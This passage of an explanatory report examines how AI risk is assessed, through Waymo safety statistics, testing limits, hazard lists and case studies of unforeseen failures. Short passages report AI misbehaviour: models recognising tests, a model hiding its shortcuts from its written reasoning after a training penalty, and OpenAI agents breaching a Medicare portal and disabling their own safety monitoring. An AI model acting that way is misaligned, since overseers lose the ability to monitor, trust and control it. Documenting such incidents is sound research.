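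With the mileage in the last row, a fleet that is actually 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test. A fleet only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles to show a reduction in deaths. Safer cars also take longer to assess because they have fewer failures to count. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the injury test requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which 100 cars could drive in about two months.

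When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the formula, that record could rule out only death rates above about 200 times that of human drivers. Trained operators were also ready to take over, so the miles were a poor guide to what the cars would do alone.

The death rate for human drivers also changes. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it rose from 1.11 to 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles early in the COVID-19 pandemic and was 1.34 in 2022. Because people had started driving more dangerously, a fleet compared against the 2022 rate would need fewer miles without a death, about 224 million.

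### What Waymo's record shows about deaths

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of the 271 million miles its cars had covered without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June. The company counted 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than it estimated for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counted 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, which is about three compared with about 58 for human drivers.

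Researchers outside the company have also found a large reduction. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps involving automated cars, whereas people often don't report theirs, so the researchers read the description of each incident and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

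The judgments were subjective, and Waymo supplied the mileage figures. About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, which helps explain why so few people were hurt. These limitations seem unlikely to explain such a large difference in crashes of all kinds. But the result applies only to Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

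Waymo's total is very close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for deaths, but that figure assumes that nobody dies, and at least two people died in crashes involving the company's driverless cars during this period. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, killing one person. One of those vehicles was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver.) In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, near Phoenix, after he ran into the back of an empty Waymo and another vehicle struck him and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona*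 (2025).

A third death occurred in August 2026, after the analysis ended and in a city it doesn't cover. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes how an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him against an empty Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. But the human death rate also includes people whose deaths were someone else's fault, so a fair comparison has to treat both sides the same way. A fleet with two deaths instead of none would need about 578 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total, to support a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

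The comparison is more favourable to Waymo if it counts how often each vehicle is in a fatal crash, which makes sense because one death may involve two cars driven by people. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about six. If Waymo's cars were in exactly two, a fleet with the human rate would have about a 6% chance of doing at least that well, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One more fatal crash would raise that chance to about 15%. The calculation is rough because the human figures come from different years and a different mix of streets.

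Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. The earlier IIHS data don't cover enough miles either. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would be expected to have only about one, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

The fall in serious injuries and other indirect evidence make it likely that Waymo's cars also reduce deaths. The cars are designed not to speed, and they can't be drunk or distracted. In the company's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The conclusion about deaths assumes that they fall roughly in line with serious injuries, which the direct count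 is still too small to confirm.

Most of the evidence came from commercial use, so a regulator who had demanded it before allowing driverless taxis would never have received it. Kalra and Paddock had foreseen this problem and recommended pilot studies, so that confidence could grow during use.

### Where AI systems break the assumptions

The 3/p formula works only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will encounter. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, with hardly any snow and no motorways. In the IIHS study, the reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes, its rate was slightly higher than the human one. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to new places. Crash counts also omit dangerous acts that hurt nobody. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data,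 including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions one example, driving past stopped school buses.

A chatbot's developer has much less control over what people ask than a taxi company has over where its cars go, and a small gap in the tests can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose the 30 million test prompts leave out a type of question that makes up 1 in 1,000 real exchanges, perhaps questions about medicines in a language the testers don't speak. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 of these, a billion exchanges a day will produce 10,000 harmful answers, although the clean tests had seemed to limit the number to 100.

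The trials also have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't. A developer might produce 30 million prompts by writing 10,000 variations on each of 3,000 questions. If the chatbot's success depended only on the underlying question, the developer would have only 3,000 independent trials, enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10 million.

A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A single-try score is a reasonable estimate of how often a model gets this kind of question wrong. It doesn't show which questions the model will reliably get right, because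 a model that answers correctly once may fail when someone asks again in slightly different words. If the hospital's triage model correctly ranks one patient with a certain kind of chest pain, the hospital can't assume it will do the same for other such patients.

Testing also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly, every change creates a new system with no test record, even a change made to fix a failure found in testing. Suppose the hospital sees 100 patients a day and the supplier updates the triage model every month. Each version will handle about 3,000 patients before the next one replaces it, so even if it never fails, the hospital can conclude only that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

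Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company says this is normal in vehicle safety research and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons. It assesses each new version separately before release. The combined figure still shows how the service as a whole has performed, and the results have been fairly steady. Earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below the human rates, compared with 68% in the latest IIHS study. That record gives some reason to trust the company's process for making changes, but the next update could still introduce a serious new fault.

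Finally, the system has to behave in tests as it does in use. An aircraft component can't detect that it is being tested, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that advanced language models now often recognise that they may be in a test. This doesn't prove that they behave differently in tests. If they do, though, running more tests that they can recognise will only give a more precise estimate of how they behave when tested.

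### Can developers forecast rare failures from common ones?

The 3/p formula uses only whether each trial failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gets more information from each trial. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers estimated this probability for each prompt, which let them compare prompts that had all seemed safe in an ordinary test.

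Small probabilities add up over many uses. If people send 10,000 prompts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 10%. But much of the danger often comes from a few prompts with an unusually high chance of a harmful answer, and a larger set of prompts is likely to contain worse ones. The researchers wanted to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set than they had tested.

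They converted each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the statistical theory of extreme values predicts that the highest score in a set of n prompts will follow roughly a straight line:

highest score ≈ c + d × log n

The constants c and d depend on the model and the behaviour. The researchers estimated them from the ten highest scores in a small test, extended the line to a larger n, and converted the result back into a probability.

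To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all intended to obtain instructions for making it. They treated a small part of each set as the test and a much larger part as real use. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, starting at 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. A simpler statistical method underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

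This counters the claim that tests can reveal only the failures that occur in them. A developer could use it to find and fix a dangerous weakness before any user encounters it. But a factor of ten is still a large error. If a forecast is too low by that much, a developer who expects 100 harmful answers a day will get 1,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

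The method also assumes that the straight line continues. Butler and Finelli's bug-fixing trend was a similar extrapolation, but to failure rates too low for anyone to check. Jones and colleagues could check theirs up to 90,000 prompts in these experiments. A chatbot with a billion exchanges a day would receive more than 10,000 times as many, and the line may not stay straight that far. Because the estimate depends on only ten scores, an unlucky choice of test prompts can also shift it considerably.

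More prompts of the same kind won't fix a test set that differs from real use. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a small trial with real users could reduce the difference, though it wouldn't cover later changes in use. Their test prompts also came from a program that didn't learn from earlier refusals, whereas people who get an unhelpful answer often rephrase the question.

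Before forecasting, a developer has to choose a behaviour and be able to recognise it in the model's output. The hospital could use the method to estimate how often a triage language model will rank a heart attack as a minor complaint, but it couldn't have forecast its doctors' loss of skill this way, because that harm doesn't appear in any single answer.

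## Can a list of possible harms ever be complete?

Someone has to think of a harm before anyone can test for it or forecast how often it will occur. Assessors in nuclear power and aerospace have a set procedure for this, which researchers have adapted to AI. It helps people find harms they would otherwise miss, but assessors still have to decide when they have looked hard enough.

### From a hazard to a risk level

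In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues set out the procedure for general-purpose AI systems and built a spreadsheet to guide assessors through it.

The assessors first look for hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, in the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they imagine the system having as much of it as is plausible, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They have to consider harm both when the system works well and when it fails.

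They then turn each hazard into a scenario, a chain of steps that ends in harm. Suppose the hospital's supplier can update the triage model remotely. A faulty update might make the model rank chest pain too low, the staff might not notice, and a patient might die waiting. The assessors estimate the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. With invented figures for one year, this gives

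1/10 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/200

The framework uses broad bands because exact figures for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. A probability of 1 in 200 falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Severity has six bands. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million of damage, the next at 20 deaths, and the highest at 500 million deaths. A table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the faulty update scores 3. If many hospitals used the same model, so that one bad update could kill 20 people, the update would score 4.

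The next step is to consider safeguards, such as testing every update on data from past patients before the hospital installs it. If this cut the probability to 1 in 2,000, the risk level would fall from 3 to 2. This remaining level is the residual risk, which the hospital has to accept or reduce further. Some industries have fixed limits for this decision. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Leading AI developers more often set thresholds for what a model can do, which don't measure how likely harm is. Many AI safeguards are also so new that there is little evidence of how well they work in real use, so a figure like the tenfold reduction above may be largely a guess.

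Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they describe their method as sampling. Before they stop examining each aspect of the system, assessors decide whether they have "sampled sufficiently" and record their reasons. The criteria depend on the aspect, the context and the information available, so there is no general test of whether the decision was right.

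The final report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios the assessors considered. Treating that as the highest risk overall assumes that their list is complete. A missing scenario can make the result too low but never too high. If the faulty update is the worst scenario listed, the card will show a 2, even if an unlisted scenario would have scored 7.

### Do the lists converge?

If many people list harms independently and keep naming the same ones, there may be few left to find. The AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lets readers compare such lists. It started in August 2024 with 777 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. By April 2025 it had 1,612 entries from 65 documents (updated version of *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024).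 The latest published count, from March 2026, is 1,725 entries from 74 documents (*The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

Each entry is one document's description of a risk, so this growth doesn't show that new kinds of harm keep appearing. Slattery and colleagues recorded risks as the sources presented them, and they note that people often use different words for the same concern. Ten documents that each warn about biased hiring software could add ten entries without adding a new kind of harm.

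The count also depends on how finely each document divides its subject. The 22 documents added by April 2025 contributed 835 entries, about 38 each, while the next nine raised the total by only 113, about 13 each. This slowdown isn't evidence that the list is nearly finished, nor was the earlier jump evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

The repository's categories have changed much less, growing from 23 subdomains to 24. The new one covers risks from several AI systems interacting, according to Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. This looks more like convergence, but the categories are very broad. "Lack of capability or robustness" could include a missed tumour, a car crash and many failures that nobody has imagined yet.

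None of the 65 documents in the comparison covered all 24 subdomains. The most complete covered 19, and the average was 8. Combining lists is therefore a good way to find harms that somebody else already knows about. For example, the subdomain on loss of human agency includes people losing mental abilities because they have handed decisions to AI. A hospital that read this entry might have asked about its doctors' skills before any study had measured the problem. It would still have to look elsewhere for many medical hazards, because the researchers left out lists that covered only one sector.

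### Estimating what is still unseen

Records of actual incidents allow a numerical estimate of how much is missing. The method comes from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as wartime codebreakers. It says that

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of incidents

If assessors have recorded 200 incidents, and 30 kinds have occurred only once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

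This works because 30 of the 200 incidents were the only example of their kind. If one incident is removed at random, there is a 30/200 chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 199. If the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds of harm remain unseen or how bad they are. The 15% could consist of one fairly common kind or thousands of rare ones. The estimate also depends on how the assessors define a kind. It will be zero if they file every incident under "the software was wrong", because no kind will have occurred only once, and 100% if they treat every incident as unique.

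A bigger problem for AI is that the next incident may not come from the same source. Suppose all 200 incidents involved chatbots that could only answer questions, and the developer then lets them make payments. If half of the incidents now come from payments, and these are all new at first, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind becomes

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 100% = 57.5%

Nothing in the original 200 incidents could have revealed this.

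The records are also a poor sample of what has already happened. Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attract the most attention over the most likely or most severe. A gradual loss of skill among doctors, for example, might never produce an incident that anyone would report. A low estimate is therefore only weak evidence that a list is complete, although a high one is still a good reason to think it is incomplete.

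### Systems without a defined use

Many established methods for finding hazards start from what a system is supposed to do. In a hazard and operability study, assessors apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a design. For the triage model, they might ask what happens if there is no oxygen reading, or if more patients arrive than usual. These questions make sense because the hospital knows what a complete record and an ordinary day look like.

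The developer of a general-purpose language model has no such baseline. People use the same model to sort patients, draft contracts and ask about medicines, so an input that is strange in one setting can be normal in another. Companies that build on the model often adapt it, which makes it harder to separate users from producers. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list what each part of such a product depends on. Two companies can therefore both miss a hazard that arises from how their work fits together.

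The hospital can make up for some of what is missing by limiting its use of the model, perhaps to adults with recorded vital signs who speak the same language. It can then check for cases that fall outside those limits.

### Harms that arise in an organisation or society

Some harms appear only once people and institutions have adapted to a system. Wisakanto and colleagues describe diagnostic software with a slight bias against some patients. If many healthcare providers adopt similar models, the same group is at a disadvantage at all of them, and medical practice gradually adjusts to the software.

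An accurate system can make things worse in this way. Suppose two doctors each miss a certain disease 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A patient who sees both has a 1% chance that both will miss it. Now suppose both doctors rely on the same model, which misses the disease 5% of the time. The model misses the disease half as often as either doctor did, but a second opinion no longer helps, so the patient's risk of a missed diagnosis rises from 1% to 5%. A test of the model would show only the improvement from 10% to 5%.

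To help assessors think of such effects, the framework lists ways a risk can spread or grow, such as many small harms adding up or many organisations making the same mistake. Assessors apply these to each scenario. Estimates of these effects usually rely on expert judgement, because there is little data on how a whole society will respond.

The people affected may notice other harms. Ziosi and colleagues describe an engineering standard that, in its example of driverless cars, lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the people to consider. But methods for involving such groups remain limited or little used.

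### Harms from systems that interact

AI systems can also cause harm together that none of them would cause alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same underlying model.

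The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Neither testing a model alone nor testing a team on only one of the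 tasks would have predicted these results.

On the sepsis task, teams seem to have done worse than single agents mainly because each agent kept to its own part of the work. Teams were less likely to test the whole finished program or to try to fix a harm they had found. After the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. However, an AI model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. The researchers also tested the explanation more directly by having the manager write a safety specification and putting one agent in charge of safety. These teams performed about as well as single agents. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

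Those agents shared a goal, but in practice many agents will work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of agents that each served one person with a single agent that served everyone. In one simulation, patients with urgent needs contacted a fully booked clinic. The agents had to book each urgent patient in time and find a new slot for anyone whose routine appointment they moved.

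When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, separate agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded for 57% of urgent patients, compared with 93% for a single agent. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the figures were 70% and 85%. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was usually not the problem. Often, an agent had booked the urgent patient on a later day to avoid moving someone else's appointment, which might seem considerate when viewed in isolation.

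Groups of separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four types of simulation, which included 77 scenarios. In the clinic simulation, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But Paliskara and colleagues designed these instructions for failures they had already seen, and other simulations needed different remedies. A harm of this kind may be easy to fix once it is found, but finding it requires running the agents together.

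Even very thorough tests of individual agents may not be enough, because groups can perform very differently even when their members' individual choices look almost the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options to complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt included a number, which was the same for all nine agents in one condition and different for each agent in the other. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts. Agents using Google's Gemini chose option A 142 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 144 times out of 216 with different ones. Yet only one of the 24 groups with shared numbers completed all eight jobs, compared with 13 of the 24 with different numbers.

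*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a study of route choice, recommends testing whole populations of agents for this reason. Such tests would find some of these harms, but nobody can test every combination. A hospital with 20 AI systems has 190 possible pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. The supplier of each system may not know which others the hospital uses.

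### What an incomplete list is good for

An incomplete assessment can still be useful. Thinking of the faulty update gives the hospital a reason to check updates, which is worth doing even if the list misses other harms. Some safeguards also work against causes that nobody has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working backwards from harms as well as forwards from hazards. The hospital could start from a patient waiting too long and set an alarm for long waits, which would go off whether the cause was a bad update, a broken sensor or something nobody had considered. The alarm wouldn't detect the doctors' loss of skill, though, because that may do no visible harm until the model is switched off.

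An incomplete assessment can also satisfy the law. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, not every possible harm.

This is a good defence of assessment, but it doesn't justify treating the result as a verdict on the whole system. Someone who sees only a 2 on the report card could easily take it as one, although Wisakanto and colleagues advise reading the card alongside the full records and other kinds of evidence. Which harms are foreseeable also depends on how hard people have looked for them.

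The researchers who build these tools don't regard the problem as solved. Wisakanto and Slattery both helped write the review by Ziosi and colleagues, which the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published in February 2026. In it, they attribute some gaps to failures to apply what people already know, such as the need to consider unintended uses and consult those affected. They attribute others to traditional risk management, which doesn't fit advanced AI well. They leave open how to identify events that have never happened before, account for complex interactions and unknown risks, and anticipate harms that emerge only after other companies have built a developer's model into their products.

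## How do gaps in developers' knowledge turn into errors?

When an AI system has caused unintended harm, investigators can often work out whether anyone could have predicted it. Sometimes nobody could. In other cases, people outside the development team already had the relevant knowledge, or someone inside raised a concern and managers released the system anyway. Each case needs a different remedy. For example, wider consultation and more research will not help if managers overrule the people who already know about the risk.

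Hindsight makes errors look more predictable than they were. Once people know what went wrong, they can usually find an earlier warning that fits, and they forget the warnings about problems that never happened. It is fairer to ask whether the team could have found the problem before release, with the time and data it had, without knowing what to look for.

### When nobody knew

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past school buses that had stopped for children. US states require drivers to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

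Waymo had already programmed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and the older feature made it drive on. The earliest incident Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

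Waymo's engineers apparently didn't know that the two features would combine in this way, and few people would have guessed it. But the law on school buses was old and clear, so testing every new release in a simulation with a stopped school bus might have exposed the error before anyone understood its cause. The recall report doesn't explain why the company's tests missed it.

Media reports of the danger prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were boarding and leaving buses. NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would do so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, but the district reported five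 incidents in November after the company said it had made the change (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents and was repeating its request (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote human assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The November update couldn't have prevented this error, because the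 software had stopped the car and a person gave the wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterwards (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Most incidents could have happened after the update even if it made them much rarer, because the original fault was on the road for about two months, while the investigation continued for nearly a year after the correction. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

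A mistake in training can also go unnoticed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

AI agents create a broader version of this problem, because their developers don't know in advance which steps an agent will take to finish a task. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…*, Fortune, October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister considered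 the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026).

It is reasonable to expect developers to predict that an agent with internet access will sometimes go where it shouldn't, and to limit its access, though it would be unfair to expect OpenAI to have predicted a breach of that particular portal. With each published case, developers have less excuse for a similar one. But OpenAI's understanding is still incomplete. In October it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and it had no satisfying explanation for them (ABC News, October 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

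### When people outside the team knew

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to find those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically put forward anyone with a score above the 97th percentile for the extra care. Black patients at that score had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

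The cause was what the maker chose to predict. Nobody has a single, precise measure of how much care a person needs, but insurers record what each patient costs, so the maker trained the algorithm to predict the following year's medical costs. Sicker patients generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and distrust or discrimination once patients get there. Because of this cost gap, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, although race was not one of its inputs.

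The researchers tested for bias by checking whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome, and E is the average. If Y is cost, the algorithm nearly passed, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But it clearly failed if Y is the number of chronic illnesses. A developer who checked only the quantity the algorithm predicted would have found little wrong.

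Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that is not available in advance. When they trained their own predictors, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black with cost as the target and 26.7% Black with chronic illness as the target.

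Health researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. In the maker's defence, the whole industry used cost as a measure of need. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. To foresee the harm, someone would have had to connect a finding from health economics with a technical choice that looked sensible.

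But the maker could have checked for the bias without knowing about that research. After the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated their analysis on its own records of nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost then reduced the bias by 84%. The harm was foreseeable in the sense that an ordinary comparison of how ill patients with equal scores were would have revealed it.

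The sepsis model that scored only 0.63 on independent validation has a similar history. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan reported the 0.63 score in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

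The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's model fell short of its claimed accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records, although experts knew that hospitals and departments bill in different ways. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to find sepsis that doctors had already recognised, although such a tool is meant to help with the cases they miss. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. By that standard, the model alerted staff to nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of them had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that it missed about two-thirds of the cases.

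Epic disputed the study. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its timing. A doctor could have questioned Epic's definition before release, so that part of the error was foreseeable. But no one could have predicted exactly how well the model would perform at each hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the model produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Each hospital had to test the model on its own patients, and many hospitals install such tools without doing so.

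Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. False alarms remained common, because at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

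The hospital with the triage model could repeat Epic's error. If the supplier trained the model on doctors' past urgency ratings, the model would learn to repeat the doctors' mistakes, and a test against those ratings would count them as correct.

### How common is the problem?

An algorithm and a sepsis model can't show how often such gaps occur. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021), in *Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, looked for a pattern across many projects. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as health care, farming and wildlife conservation in India, the United States and four African countries. The researchers were interested in "data cascades", in which an early problem with data leads to larger problems later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more. They described four main causes,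 and some people named several:

| Cause | Share of those interviewed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The real world was messier than the training data | 54.7% | Weather moved traffic cameras slightly, and the system failed to detect violations |
| Developers didn't know enough about the field | 43.4% | A system for predicting poaching lacked data on most of the attacks |
| The people collecting data had other priorities | 32.1% | Location trackers recorded once an hour instead of every five minutes |
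| Organisations documented their data poorly | 20.8% | A project lost four months of medical robotics data |

In the poaching case, the developers learned of the missing attacks only after release, when the patrollers who used the system told them its predictions were wrong. The patrols were already short of resources, so sending them to the wrong places could have left animals unprotected elsewhere. The patrollers had the information from the start, so preventing the error didn't require a new study. Developers often worked with experts in the relevant field, but mostly to collect data or fix problems, and seldom throughout a project.

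Other failures were harder to anticipate. A drop of oil on a lens could make a healthy tissue sample look cancerous, and problems with equipment or surroundings sometimes took two or three years to appear. A developer who knows that lenses get dirty may still not know which kind of dirt will cause the model to make errors.

Sambasivan and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through personal and professional networks, relied on what the interviewees remembered, and counted people rather than errors, so the figures don't measure how often AI projects fail. The interviewees were also explaining their failures with hindsight. The interviews are better evidence of how the problems arise, and people in several countries and industries gave similar accounts.

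### When someone inside had a warning

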